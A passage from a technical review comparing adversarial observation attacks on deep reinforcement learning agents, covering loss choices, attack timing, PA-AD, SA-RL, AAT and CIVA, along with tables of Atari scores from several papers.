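| C | 0.4 | +5 | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.0 | −5 | 3.0 | 0.37 |

Under the worst-action loss, FGSM darkens the pixel, which raises D to 2.75, but the agent still takes A. Under the weighted loss, B and C together outweigh D, so FGSM brightens the pixel. This raises B to 3.25, and the agent takes B and loses 2.5. The expected-value loss gives the same result.

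If one action is much worse than all the others, the weighted loss has little advantage over the worst-action loss. In the three-action example, C has 94 per cent of the total cost, so the two losses behave almost identically and fail at the same budget. The weighted loss is also highest when each action's probability equals its share of the total cost. Against a DQN, an attack using this loss may therefore keep maintaining the probabilities of milder mistakes after the worst action already ranks first.

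### When the largest immediate cost is the wrong target

A Q-value assumes that the agent plays well after its next action, but an attacker who alters later frames as well will prevent that. Imagine a game in which the agent chooses one of two doors. The invented scores show what it would earn behind each:

| Door | Score if the attacker stops | Score if the attacker continues |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 |
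| Right | 8 | 6 |

The agent's Q-value is 10 for the left door and 8 for the right, so it prefers the left. An attacker using the worst-action loss makes it take the right door, and continued attacks then reduce its score to 6. If the attacker had let it take the left door and attacked only afterwards, the score would have been 0.

Sun and colleagues constructed games of this kind to prove that worst-action attacks can miss the lowest possible score. They also note that "worst action" is ambiguous, because an action's value depends on how the agent plays afterwards. An attacker could calculate values for the worst possible play from then on. With the doors, those values would be 0 for left and 6 for right, so the attacker would correctly steer the agent left. But this means assuming that the attacker can induce any mistake at any time, which a limited budget may not allow. Sun and colleagues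 proved that either definition can fail. Attackers who plan over a whole game try to avoid this problem.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Standen and colleagues compared untargeted cross-entropy, the worst-action loss and the weighted loss on teams of agents that send each other messages. The attacker alters some of the messages that one agent receives, which changes that agent's observation but not the state of the environment.

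The experiments used five tasks. In the navigation task, three agents look for a location on a grid. In two predator–prey tasks, three agents hunt six prey, and the diagonal version allows more directions of movement than the orthogonal one. In two traffic tasks, cars have to cross junctions without colliding, with a 10-point penalty for each collision. The small version has up to five cars and one junction, and the large version has up to 20 cars and four junctions.

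Each attack used 20 iterations of PGD with a step size of 0.1 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. Standen and colleagues grouped the results by the share of time steps attacked, which was about 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The table gives average scores at the 75 per cent rate for agents that share their observations directly.

| Task | No attack | Untargeted | Worst-action | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
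| Predator–prey, orthogonal | 42.4 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Predator–prey, diagonal | 35.6 | 26.7 | 19.4 | 17.1 |
| Traffic, small | −1.3 | −9.5 | −18.3 | −18.1 |
| Traffic, large | −28.2 | −31.2 | −177.6 | −190.4 |

In these runs, the attacker altered the messages with the largest gradients, but choosing messages at random gave broadly similar results. In the large traffic task, the untargeted loss left the score at about −31 for every attack rate and both selection methods, while the weighted loss lowered it to between −164 and −220. In the orthogonal predator–prey task, the untargeted loss did slightly more damage than the other two losses at all three attack rates.

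Standen and colleagues also attacked agents that had learned to communicate in their own short code. In the navigation task, all three losses cut these agents' score from 0.68 to below 0.2 at the highest rate, but in the predator–prey and traffic tasks the attacks had much less effect than on agents that share their observations. In the large traffic task, these agents scored between −24 and −27 under attack and −25.8 without one. The losses again differed most clearly in the diagonal predator–prey task, where the worst-action loss lowered the score from 35.5 to 29.7 at the highest rate and the untargeted loss only to 34.4.

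In the navigation task, attacking about a quarter of the steps helped the agents, raising the score from 1.56 to roughly 2.0 with all three losses. Standen and colleagues suggest that the agents had settled on a mediocre strategy and that the attacks pushed them out of it. They acknowledge that this undermines their assumption of accurate Q-values, since an action that the network rates lowest may have been a good one.

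### The loss or the timing?

The result in the large traffic task is surprising because a car can only stop or go. With two actions, the weighted loss is identical to the worst-action loss, since the only alternative has the entire cost. Writing $a^*$ for the preferred action and $w$ for the other, the untargeted and worst-action gradients at $T=1$ are

$$p_w\,(\nabla Q_w-\nabla Q_{a^*})\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{a^*}\,(\nabla Q_w-\nabla Q_{a^*})$$

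The gradients of the three losses point in the same direction and differ only in length. For a given agent and step, an attack that ignores the gradient's length would therefore produce the same altered message with any of the three losses. The difference between −31 and −190 must come from a part of the attack that uses the length.

The rule for choosing when to attack is one such part. For each agent, Standen and colleagues add up the absolute gradients of the loss with respect to the selected messages. They choose the agent with the largest total as the victim and attack if the total exceeds a threshold. In their comparison of losses, each attack seems to apply this rule with its own loss. The following invented moments have equal values of $\nabla Q_w-\nabla Q_{a^*}$, with absolute entries that add up to 1:

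| Moment | Cost of the wrong action | Untargeted total | Worst-action total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and going are almost equally good | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| One choice leads to a likely collision | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

With the untargeted loss, the rule attacks when the agent is nearly indifferent between actions, whereas with the worst-action loss it attacks when the agent strongly prefers one action. A mistake does little harm in the first case and a lot in the second, so the same direction of attack can do very different amounts of damage.

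Other results in the same paper support this explanation. Standen and colleagues also ran untargeted PGD with several existing timing rules, which choose both the victim and the moment. One, from Lin and colleagues, attacks when the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is large. Another uses the ratio of the highest Q-value to one plus the lowest. In the large traffic task they gave these scores:

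| Timing rule, with the untargeted loss | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between highest and lowest | −110.5 | −188.7 | −261.1 | 96% |
| Ratio of highest to one plus lowest | −29.1 | −29.4 | −29.2 | 100% |

At the highest rate, the untargeted loss with the gap rule did more damage than either of the new losses. The ratio rule changed the victim's action every time but had almost no impact, perhaps because it kept selecting cars that were far from any other car.

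Gradient length could also matter within PGD. Standen and colleagues give a step size but don't say whether they first scale each gradient to a fixed length. If they don't, and $\nabla Q_w-\nabla Q_{a^*}$ has an $\ell_2$ length of 1, the untargeted attack would move by only 0.0018 per step when the wrong action's Q-value is 4 below the preferred action's. After 20 steps, it would have used about 4 per cent of its budget, while the worst-action attack would have reached the limit in about ten. Short steps should weaken the attack most when the preferred action has a large lead, which is when the gap rule triggers an attack. But untargeted attacks timed by this rule still changed the action 96 per cent of the time in the large traffic task, so short steps are unlikely to be the main cause there. They may contribute in the small task, where the same attacks succeeded only 23 to 54 per cent of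 the time.

Timing may also explain the difference between the losses in the diagonal predator–prey task, although this task looks like better evidence for the new losses because its agents have more than two actions. With randomly chosen messages and the gradient rule, the weighted loss lowered the score to 20.8 at the highest attack rate, while the untargeted loss lowered it to 27.3. With the gap rule, also on randomly chosen messages, the untargeted loss lowered it to 20.3. Isolating the effect of the loss would require attacking the same agents at the same moments with each loss.

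## Attacks that aim at the score of a whole game

As in the example with two doors, the action with the lowest Q-value may be the wrong target. The right target can even be the mildest mistake, as in the following game with three actions. Actions A and C end the game with rewards of 10 and 5. Action B gives no immediate reward and leads to a second choice, where good play earns 9 and a mistake earns 0. The agent's Q-values are 10 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, so it prefers A. The last column of the table assumes that the attacker can force the mistake at the second choice.

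| First action | Q-value | Final score under continued attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

The worst-action loss makes the agent choose C, and the agent finishes with a score of 5. A planning attacker makes the agent choose B, which lowers its score by only 1 according to the Q-values. The attacker then forces the mistake at the second choice, and the agent finishes with 0.

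A margin loss would also induce B, but only because B happens to be the second-best action. If the 9 points after B were safe from attack, the Q-values would be the same, but C would be the most harmful action. An attacker who knows only the Q-values can't tell these two games apart.

The best choice also depends on how reliably the attacker can force the second mistake. If the attempt works with probability $p$, inducing B leaves the agent with $9(1-p)$ on average, which is less than 5 only if $p$ is above 4/9 (about 0.44). The value of $p$ depends on the budget and the victim's network, and the attacker usually has to find it by trying.

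### The attacker's decision process

Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that finding the best attack on a fixed victim is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The victim doesn't change during the attack, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker's state is the true state $s$ of the game, and its action is an altered observation $\hat s$ within the budget. The victim, with policy $\pi$, picks an action from $\hat s$, and the game moves on from $s$:

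$$\hat P(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \hat R(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,R(s,a)$$

Here $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state and $R$ is the victim's reward, which the attacker receives with the sign reversed. The lowest expected return that the attacker can force from state $s$ is

$$W(s)=\min_{\hat s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')\Big]$$

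This has the same form as the expected-value loss, except that the bracket gives the value of each action if the attack continues. In the example, the bracket is 10 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C.

Sun and colleagues prove that a single attack achieves this minimum from every state, so the attacker never has to accept a weaker attack in one state to get a stronger one in another. The attacker can learn this attack without knowing the rules of the game, but must be able to observe the victim's rewards.

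An attacker can also replace the reversed reward with a goal of its own. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. Lowering the robot's score only keeps it away from the coins, whereas the attacker may want it to hit the bomb. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and a model learns a reward from their choices. A separate policy learns to earn that reward, and the adversary alters the victim's observations so that the victim's action probabilities resemble that policy's. States that matter more for the attack get more weight. The attack doesn't need the victim's rewards, but it does need people to compare the clips.

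### How the simpler losses compare with the best attack

Sun and colleagues call an attack's formulation optimal if every solution of its objective achieves the lowest possible return. They prove that untargeted, worst-action, expected-value and distance losses all fail to meet this definition in some games.

Suppose a policy network makes two choices in a row and gives its preferred action a probability of 0.7 each time. At the first choice, the preferred action leads to the second choice, and the alternative ends the game with 6 points. At the second, the preferred action scores 10 points and the alternative scores 0. The attacker can shift each probability by up to 0.3.

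| Attack | Preferred action, first choice | Preferred action, second choice | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| Lower both probabilities | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Raise the first, lower the second | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The best attack makes the agent more certain of its first choice. An untargeted loss misses this attack because it always lowers both probabilities. A distance loss might find it, but only by chance, because total variation distance is the same for a shift of 0.3 in either direction.

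The worst-action loss has a similar flaw when the victim samples its actions. Say three actions are worth 10, 5 and 0 points. Moving 0.1 of probability to the last action lowers the agent's expected score by 1 point if it comes from the first action and by 0.5 if it comes from the second, but the loss changes by the same amount in both cases.

These proofs show that such games exist, but not how common this structure is among Atari games, or how much less an attack with a simpler loss lowers the agent's score in games that have it.

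### Training an adversary directly on pixels

SA-RL, a later method by Zhang and colleagues, solves the attacker's decision process directly. A second neural network receives the state, outputs the altered observation and learns from the reversed rewards. It does not need the victim's parameters. Sun and colleagues tested SA-RL on four simulated robots with observations of 11 to 111 numbers, and on all four it did more damage than Robust Sarsa, the attack that trains a separate critic.

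Across 13 Atari agents, SA-RL did about as much damage as random noise. The DQN agent on Pong scored 20 under SA-RL and 21 under noise. The adversary has to choose 28,224 numbers at every step, and it can judge the whole combination only by the rewards. Longer training might have helped, but with the same number of training steps, a method that uses the victim's gradients did far better.

### PA-AD: a director and an actor

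That method is PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which splits the attack into two tasks. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the action that the victim should take. The actor, an ordinary gradient attack, searches for altered frames that make the victim take that action. On Atari, the director has at most 18 options to choose from, since the actor computes the pixel changes.

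Against a DQN, each step of training runs as follows:

1. The director receives the true frames $s$ and names a target action $\hat a$.
2. The actor searches within the budget for frames $\hat s$ that maximise $\pi(\hat a\mid\hat s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)$, where $\pi$ is the softmax of the Q-values. This is a targeted margin between probabilities.
3. The victim acts on the altered frames, and the game returns a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$.
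4. The director stores $s$, $\hat a$, $-r$ and $s'$, and updates its policy.

The director stores the action it named, even if the victim took a different one. Suppose the director names B in the opening example, but the budget is too small and the victim takes A. The director then learns that naming B in this state gives the victim 10 points, and may try C instead. Over many games, it learns which actions the actor can induce as well as which ones harm the victim. An attack that uses the worst-action loss gets no such feedback, so it keeps targeting an action that it may be unable to induce.

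For a policy network that samples its actions, the director names a direction $d$, a list with one number per action that adds up to 0. The direction (−1, 1, 0) means moving probability from the first action to the second. Ideally, the actor would move the probabilities as far as possible along exactly that line. This is hard to enforce, so the actor maximises a sum instead:

$$\|\pi(\hat s)-\pi(s)\|+\lambda\cos\big(\pi(\hat s)-\pi(s),\,d\big)$$

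The norm term raises the score for larger shifts, and the cosine term raises it for shifts closer to the named direction. With $\lambda=1$, which Sun and colleagues used, a shift of length 0.1 along that direction scores 1.1, while a shift of length 0.9 at right angles to it scores 0.9. As with the distance losses, the search has to start from slightly altered frames.

### What the optimality theorem covers

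Sun and colleagues prove that if PA-AD's director finds an optimal policy for its own decision process, the resulting attack gives the victim the lowest return possible within the attack budget. The result holds for any game, any fixed victim and any budget, assuming a finite number of states and an actor that solves its search problem exactly.

In each state, the changes that the budget permits can make a DQN take some set of actions. A perfect actor, which always finds the change with the highest targeted margin, can induce any action in that set. The director can therefore reproduce the effect of any permitted attack by naming the right actions, and an optimal director names the most harmful ones. For victims that sample their actions, the proof relies on the earlier result about pushing the action probabilities as far as the budget allows.

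A trained PA-AD attacker doesn't satisfy these conditions. Deep reinforcement learning rarely finds an optimal policy in a large game. The actor in the experiments also took a single FGSM step, which will miss some actions within reach, so even a perfect director could find only the most harmful play that FGSM can induce. Sun and colleagues therefore claim optimality for the formulation and describe the trained attacker as an approximation. It found the best attack in three small example environments, and on all 13 Atari agents it did more damage than every other attack they tested. But on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, SA-RL lowered the average score to −660 and PA-AD's continuous-action version only to −356, so PA-AD did not find the strongest attack there.

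### Choosing when to attack

PA-AD alters every frame. If an attacker can alter only a few, the choice of frames becomes part of the problem. Lin and colleagues write it with a switch $b_t$ for each of the $L$ steps, which is 1 if the attacker alters that frame and 0 if not:

$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\;R(s_1+b_1\delta_1,\dots,s_L+b_L\delta_L)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_t b_t\le\Gamma$$

Here $R$ is the victim's expected return and $\Gamma$ is the number of attacks allowed. Solving this exactly is impractical, so they use the timing rule mentioned earlier. It computes the agent's preference gap,

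$$c(s)=\max_a\pi(a\mid s)-\min_a\pi(a\mid s)$$

and attacks when $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$. For a DQN, $\pi$ is the softmax of the Q-values at $T=1$. In the invented Pong example, the gap is 0.007 when the ball is far away and 0.57 when it is about to arrive, so almost any threshold separates the two moments.

The figure of a quarter of the steps reported earlier is an average, over games, of the lowest attack rate that did as much damage as attacking every step. Lin and colleagues found these rates by trying different thresholds, and an attacker would have to do the same for each new game. In the earlier Seaquest example, where 17 actions trail the best one by 0.04, the gap in probability that is compared with the threshold is only 0.002, so a threshold that suits Pong would never trigger an attack there.

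Kos and Song choose which frames to alter using the estimate of the state's value that an A3C agent learns alongside its policy. On Pong, they altered a frame only if the estimate for the unaltered frame was above 1.4, reasoning that a high value means the agent is close to earning a reward. This altered about 120 frames per game and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, which altered about 125.

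But a high value doesn't always mean that the next action matters. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent will win the point whatever it does, so an attack at that moment is wasted. A DQN's preference gap would be close to zero then if its Q-values are accurate.

Kos and Song also tried computing a new change only every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between. This did as much damage as computing one for every frame and took less computation, but the attacker still had to alter every frame.

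### Predicting the damage before attacking

Both rules judge a moment by the agent's current outputs. An attacker with a model of the game can instead predict what an attack would lead to. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind PA-AD, call this a critical point attack. The attacker first trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. For Atari games, the network predicts the contents of the console's memory, because the position of the ball is easier to read there than from pixels. At each step, the attacker then does the following:

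1. Predict the state $M$ steps ahead if the agent plays normally.
2. For every possible sequence of $N$ induced actions, predict the state $M$ steps ahead, letting the agent play normally after the sequence ends.
3. Rate each predicted state with a danger measure $D$, and carry out a sequence if its rating differs from the one for normal play by more than a threshold $\Delta$.

For Pong, $D$ is the distance between the paddle and the ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball is approaching the agent's edge of the screen. With two induced actions and six buttons, the attacker compares 36 action sequences.

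Altering two steps was enough to defeat A3C agents on Pong and Breakout. In the same tests, the preference-gap rule needed six steps on Pong and five on Breakout, or 9.0 and 4.5 per cent of the total. These percentages imply stretches of about 67 and 111 steps, so the counts seem to refer to a single missed ball and shouldn't be compared with a quarter of the steps in a whole game.

The difference was larger in TORCS, a driving simulator. The critical point attack could make the car crash by altering one step, whereas the preference-gap rule had to alter about 80 of 400 steps for a similar effect on a separately trained agent. That agent had strong preferences on straight stretches, where it earned the most reward, but a wrong turn there did little harm. The critical point attack chose moments near corners, where the car was unstable.

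The method depends on a good prediction model and a danger measure that someone has to design for each game. The test in step 3 uses the absolute difference between the two ratings, so a sequence that moved the paddle much closer to the ball would pass as easily as one that moved it away. This matters little if the agent already plays well, because few interventions could help it much.

Lin and colleagues had already used a prediction model to lead agents to a chosen state. Their attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 that the model predicts will end nearest the target, and samples new sequences similar to those. After several rounds, it makes the agent take the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the next frame. The attack succeeded within 40 steps more than 70 per cent of the time in three of five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command,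 where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues also propose a learned adversary that needs no prediction model or danger measure. At each step, this "antagonist" outputs a target action and a number between 0 and 1, and it attacks if the number is above 0.5. It is trained on the negative of the victim's rewards, much like PA-AD's director, but it also learns when to attack. On Pong and Breakout, it had to alter three steps, one more than the critical point attack.

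The antagonist can make only a fixed number of attacks per game, but its input, the game's state, doesn't include how many it has left. An attacker with one attack left should wait for a decisive moment, while one with five left could use one on a lesser opportunity. Adding the number of attacks left to the input would let the antagonist learn this difference.

### Learning from recorded attacks

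PA-AD still has to compute a gradient for every frame it alters. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network that outputs the pixel changes in one pass. The method, AAT, uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next item in a sequence of past states, actions and changes to the observations. Separate parts of the network process shorter and longer stretches of this history.

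The training data are recordings of other attacks on the victim, such as random noise and FGSM. A network that merely imitated them would be about as effective as the recorded attacks. AAT therefore gives each recorded change $\delta$ an advantage, which estimates how much more it achieves for the attacker than a baseline $V$ for the same situation:

$$A=Q(s,a,\delta)-V(s,a),\qquad \tilde A=\frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|}$$

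The transformer learns which changes correspond to which values of $\tilde A$. During an attack, a second network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer produces a change to match it. AAT can thus combine the effective parts of recordings that were mediocre overall.

The formula for $\tilde A$ keeps every advantage between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, advantages of 0.1, 1 and 10 become 0.09, 0.5 and 0.91. The ranking of the changes stays the same, but a change whose advantage is badly overestimated can no longer dominate. AAT in effect multiplies the probability of each change by $e^{\omega\tilde A}$, where $\omega$ sets the strength of the preference. At $\omega=1$, an advantage of 10 multiplies the probability by about 2.5, compared with about 22,000 without the correction.

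He and colleagues prove that the correction gives at least as good a lower bound on the attack's performance, provided that it doesn't increase the largest error in the estimated advantages and that the total correction stays within a limit. The condition on errors matters most, because the correction can make an accurate estimate worse. At $\lambda=1$, for example, it changes a correct estimate of 5 to 0.83. The theorem therefore supports the correction only where the original estimates are poor enough for shrinking them to help.

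The printed equations also define $Q$'s training reward as the victim's reward. A high advantage would then indicate changes that help the victim, so the training presumably uses this reward with its sign reversed.

He et al. argue that earlier learned attacks are weaker because each change ignores the changes before it. But if the victim has no memory and the attacker observes the full state, the attacker has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so ignoring earlier changes is not a limitation in principle. History could still help on Atari, where four frames may leave out facts about the game, and it may make a good attack easier to learn. AAT did more damage than PA-AD in their Breakout tests, but the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute this to linking the changes over time.

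### Searching where the victim's critic is sensitive

*CIVA* attacks DreamerV3, an agent with a memory. The agent combines each new image with a running internal summary of earlier ones, so an altered frame can affect decisions long after it has passed. The attacker's decision process therefore has to include the summary in its state. The summary also dilutes changes that vary from one frame to the next, so the attack builds all its changes from the same small set of patterns.

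It finds the patterns before the game starts. On an ordinary run of the agent, eight steps of PGD per frame look for changes that lower the value the agent's critic gives to the altered image. After 600 frames, a singular value decomposition extracts the 32 patterns whose combinations best reproduce the 600 changes. During the attack, PGD searches for 32 coefficients, one per pattern, instead of 12,288 separate pixel values. The attack then blends the result $\alpha_t^\star$ with the previous frame's coefficients:

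$$\alpha_t=0.75\,\alpha_{t-1}+0.25\,\alpha_t^\star$$

If the search settles on a new set of coefficients, the blend has moved about 68 per cent of the way to it after four frames.

The loss is the critic's value for the altered image. As the previous section explained, this estimate can fall while the agent keeps choosing good actions, but it does cover the whole future return. When the attack used the agent's prediction of the next reward instead, it cut the score of a simulated walking robot by 5 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the full method.

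Two other variants on the same robot test the choice of patterns. With 32 random patterns, the score fell by 7 per cent. The small drop is unsurprising, because 32 random directions out of 12,288 capture on average only 0.26 per cent of a gradient's squared length. PGD over all the pixels cut the score by 13 per cent, half as much as the full method, although it could have produced any change that the 32 patterns allow. Either PGD stopped well short of the critic's lowest value, or lowering that value on each frame poorly predicts lost reward.

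The attack without blending cut the score by 27 per cent, so blending doesn't explain the difference. But the restricted search starts each frame from the previous frame's coefficients. If the search over all pixels started from scratch on each frame, some of its disadvantage would come from having only eight steps to build up a change. Each of these percentages is an average over five runs.

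## Effectiveness and cost compared on Atari games

Four games recur in tests of attacks and defences on Atari: Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* uses them for direct comparison with two earlier defence papers, and suggests they were chosen there because they are easy for Q-learning. They also make attacks easy to measure. A good agent scores 21 in almost every episode of Pong and close to 34 in Freeway, so a few episodes are enough to reveal a drop. The practical minimum score is −21 in Pong and 0 in the other three.

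A game's minimum score matters when papers report drops in score as percentages. *CIVA* reports a drop of 85.7 per cent in Pong, where the agent's score fell from 21 to 3. The minimum score in Pong is −21, so an agent that lost every point would have a drop of 200 per cent by the same formula. Measured against the full range of 42 points, CIVA's drop was 43 per cent, and the agent was still ahead of its opponent.

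### Budgets, victims and repeated games

Defence papers usually attack with budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. Ordinary DQNs already score close to the minimum at 1/255, so Sun and colleagues used budgets from 0.0002 to 0.005 to compare attacks on undefended agents. Twelve of their 13 budgets are below one grey level, and an 8-bit image cannot store changes that small. *CIVA* allows 24/255, about 470 times Sun and colleagues' smallest budget.

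Sun and colleagues also ran 100-step PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.005, each targeting a randomly chosen wrong output. The attacks always succeeded against a Pong DQN, but only 15 per cent of the time against a photograph classifier with a similar network. They attribute the difference to training, which in a classifier widens the gap between the correct label's score and the rest. A DQN only learns to estimate values accurately, and those values may be close together.

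Victim agents with the same name can differ a lot between papers. Sun and colleagues gave their undefended agents the usual stack of four frames. The agents in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* receive a single frame of 7,056 numbers. The defended DQNs of Zhang and colleagues choose from at most six actions. Sun and colleagues point out that these simplifications can make an agent easier to defend.

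Sample sizes range from 1,000 games per undefended agent in Sun and colleagues' work to 20 in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* and five in *CIVA*. The figures after the ± sign also measure different things. For an ordinary DQN on RoadRunner, Sun and colleagues report ±4,447, the spread of single-game scores. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* reports ±973, the uncertainty of a 20-game average. Multiplying 973 by $\sqrt{20}$ gives a single-game spread of about 4,350, so the two agents' scores vary by nearly the same amount. Neither figure shows how well the attack would work on another network trained from different starting weights.

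*CIVA* does not report the spread of its scores. Its six Pong scores under attack, each an average over five games, are all whole numbers, although an average of five whole-number scores has only about a one-in-five chance of being whole. The paper may have rounded them, or the five games may have gone almost identically, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single game.

### Scores side by side

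The table below combines results from four papers. Its first 16 rows come from Sun and colleagues, whose comparison covers the most games and losses. In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked Rainbow agents without access to their gradients. The remaining rows come from *CIVA* and from the tests of AAT, the transformer that learns from recorded attacks.

The step counts in the headings apply to the first 13 rows. In the other rows, a number in brackets gives the steps per frame, except in the *SEBA* rows, where it gives the victim queries per frame. The worst-action column also contains an attack that uses a critic's values, and the KL column contains MAD. SA-RL is the learned adversary that chooses every pixel itself.

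| Source | Game and victim | ε | No attack | Cross-entropy (1 step) | Cross-entropy with momentum (10) | Worst-action (10) | KL (10) | PA-AD (1) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 19 | SA-RL 94 |
| | Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 | −21 | SA-RL 20 |
| | RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 0 | SA-RL 43,615 |
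| | Freeway, DQN | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 9 | SA-RL 34 |
| | Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 2,304 | SA-RL 8,152 |
| | Alien, DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 869 | 256 | SA-RL 1,693 |
| | Tutankham, DQN | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 130 | 0 | SA-RL 202 |
| | Breakout, A2C | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 74 | – | 304 | 44 | SA-RL 353 |
| | Seaquest, A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 356 | 179 | – | 46 | 4 | SA-RL 1,752 |
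| | Pong, A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 18 | −13 | SA-RL 20 |
| | Alien, A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,062 | 940 | – | 1,482 | 507 | SA-RL 1,661 |
| | Tutankham, A2C | 0.001 | 258 | 139 | 134 | – | 196 | 71 | SA-RL 260 |
| | RoadRunner, A2C | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 | 5,410 | – | 31,856 | 2,773 | SA-RL 36,550 |
| | RoadRunner, defended DQN | 3/255 | 39,102 | 9,808 (30) | 35,598 (30) | 39,866 (30) | 18,994 (30) | 1,366 (30) | Noise 23,766 |
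| | BankHeist, defended DQN | 3/255 | 1,060 | 801 (30) | 460 (30) | 842 (30) | 1,023 (30) | 397 (30) | Noise 1,011 |
| | BankHeist, defended A3C | 3/255 | 847 | 644 (30) | 822 (30) | 842 (30) | 834 (30) | 620 (30) | Noise 848 |
| Huang, Jin and colleagues | Freeway, Rainbow | 8/255 | 34 | – | – | 24 (20) | 21 (11) | 6 (0) | SEBA 10, SA-RL 32 |
| | Pong, Rainbow | 8/255 | 21 | – | – | 14 (20) | 15 (11) | −21 (0) | SEBA 3, SA-RL 18 |
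| | Alien, Rainbow | 8/255 | 8,858 | – | – | 3,911 (20) | 3,364 (11) | 443 (0) | SEBA 982, SA-RL 7,400 |
| He and colleagues | Breakout, DQN | $\ell_2$ limit | 356 | 34 | – | – | – | 46 | AAT 7, Carlini–Wagner 43 |
| | Breakout, A3C | $\ell_2$ limit | 385 | 35 | – | – | – | 54 | AAT 8, Carlini–Wagner 46 |
| | Breakout, TRPO | $\ell_2$ limit | 416 | 35 | – | – | – | 48 | AAT 6, Carlini–Wagner 45 |
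| | Breakout, PPO | $\ell_2$ limit | 427 | 41 | – | – | – | 66 | AAT 7, Carlini–Wagner 50 |
| *CIVA* | Pong, DreamerV3 | 24/255 | 21 | – | – | – | 7 | 17 | CIVA 3, DAPGD 19 |

### What the loss contributes

The first 13 rows compare attacks on the same agent with the same budget, but the attacks differ in search method as well as loss. The cross-entropy attack used a single FGSM step, while the worst-action and KL attacks used ten iterations each. Cross-entropy still beat each of them on all but one of the agents tested, so extra steps can't explain its advantage.

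The worst-action loss did better on only one DQN game, RoadRunner, where it left the agent with an average score of 5,765. The spread of 12,331 is more than twice that average. An agent that scored about 32,000 in 18 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest would produce these figures, so the attack may wipe out the agent's score in most episodes but have no effect in a few.

The momentum column uses a method from Ezgi Korkmaz's *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. Each step keeps a fraction of the previous step's direction, which smooths out changes in the gradient. Sun and colleagues set this fraction to 0.5, and found only minor differences when they tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9.

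A ten-step attack with momentum did more damage than one FGSM step on 12 of the 13 ordinary agents and tied on Freeway. It used ten times as many gradients, but the gain was often small, such as one point in Boxing and four points in the DQN's Tutankham games. The comparison changes both the number of steps and the use of momentum, so it can't show which of them helped.

The three defended rows come closer to isolating the effect of the loss. Sun and colleagues took agents that other groups had trained to resist attacks, and ran every attack with 30 steps of PGD and a step size of one tenth of the budget. Cross-entropy lowered the score more than KL and the worst-action loss did on all three agents. On RoadRunner, the agent scored 9,808 points under cross-entropy, 18,994 under KL and 39,866 under the worst-action loss, which had no effect. Random noise lowered the RoadRunner score to 23,766,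 perhaps because the worst-action attack couldn't make the agent choose its worst action.

These rows favour cross-entropy when the budget is barely enough to change the agent's action. They don't cover cases where the attacker can induce any action and only has to choose a harmful one. They also don't show whether momentum helps in general, since it made the attack far weaker on RoadRunner but stronger against the defended DQN on BankHeist.

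PA-AD outperformed the cross-entropy attack on the defended agents because of its choice of target. Both attacks used a cross-entropy loss with the same search method and budget, but PA-AD's actor aimed for the action that its director chose. This lowered the RoadRunner score from 9,808 to 1,366. On the ordinary agents, both attacks took one step, but they used different losses as well as different targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target.

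### How far the newer results agree

SEBA is a black-box attack, so it must find harmful changes without the victim's gradient. A generator network turns each frame into a set of pixel changes. A "shadow" critic estimates the victim's return after it receives an altered frame, and the critic's gradient trains the generator. A third network learns to distinguish altered frames from real ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that look natural. A world model predicts the next frame and reward, so part of the training can use simulated games.

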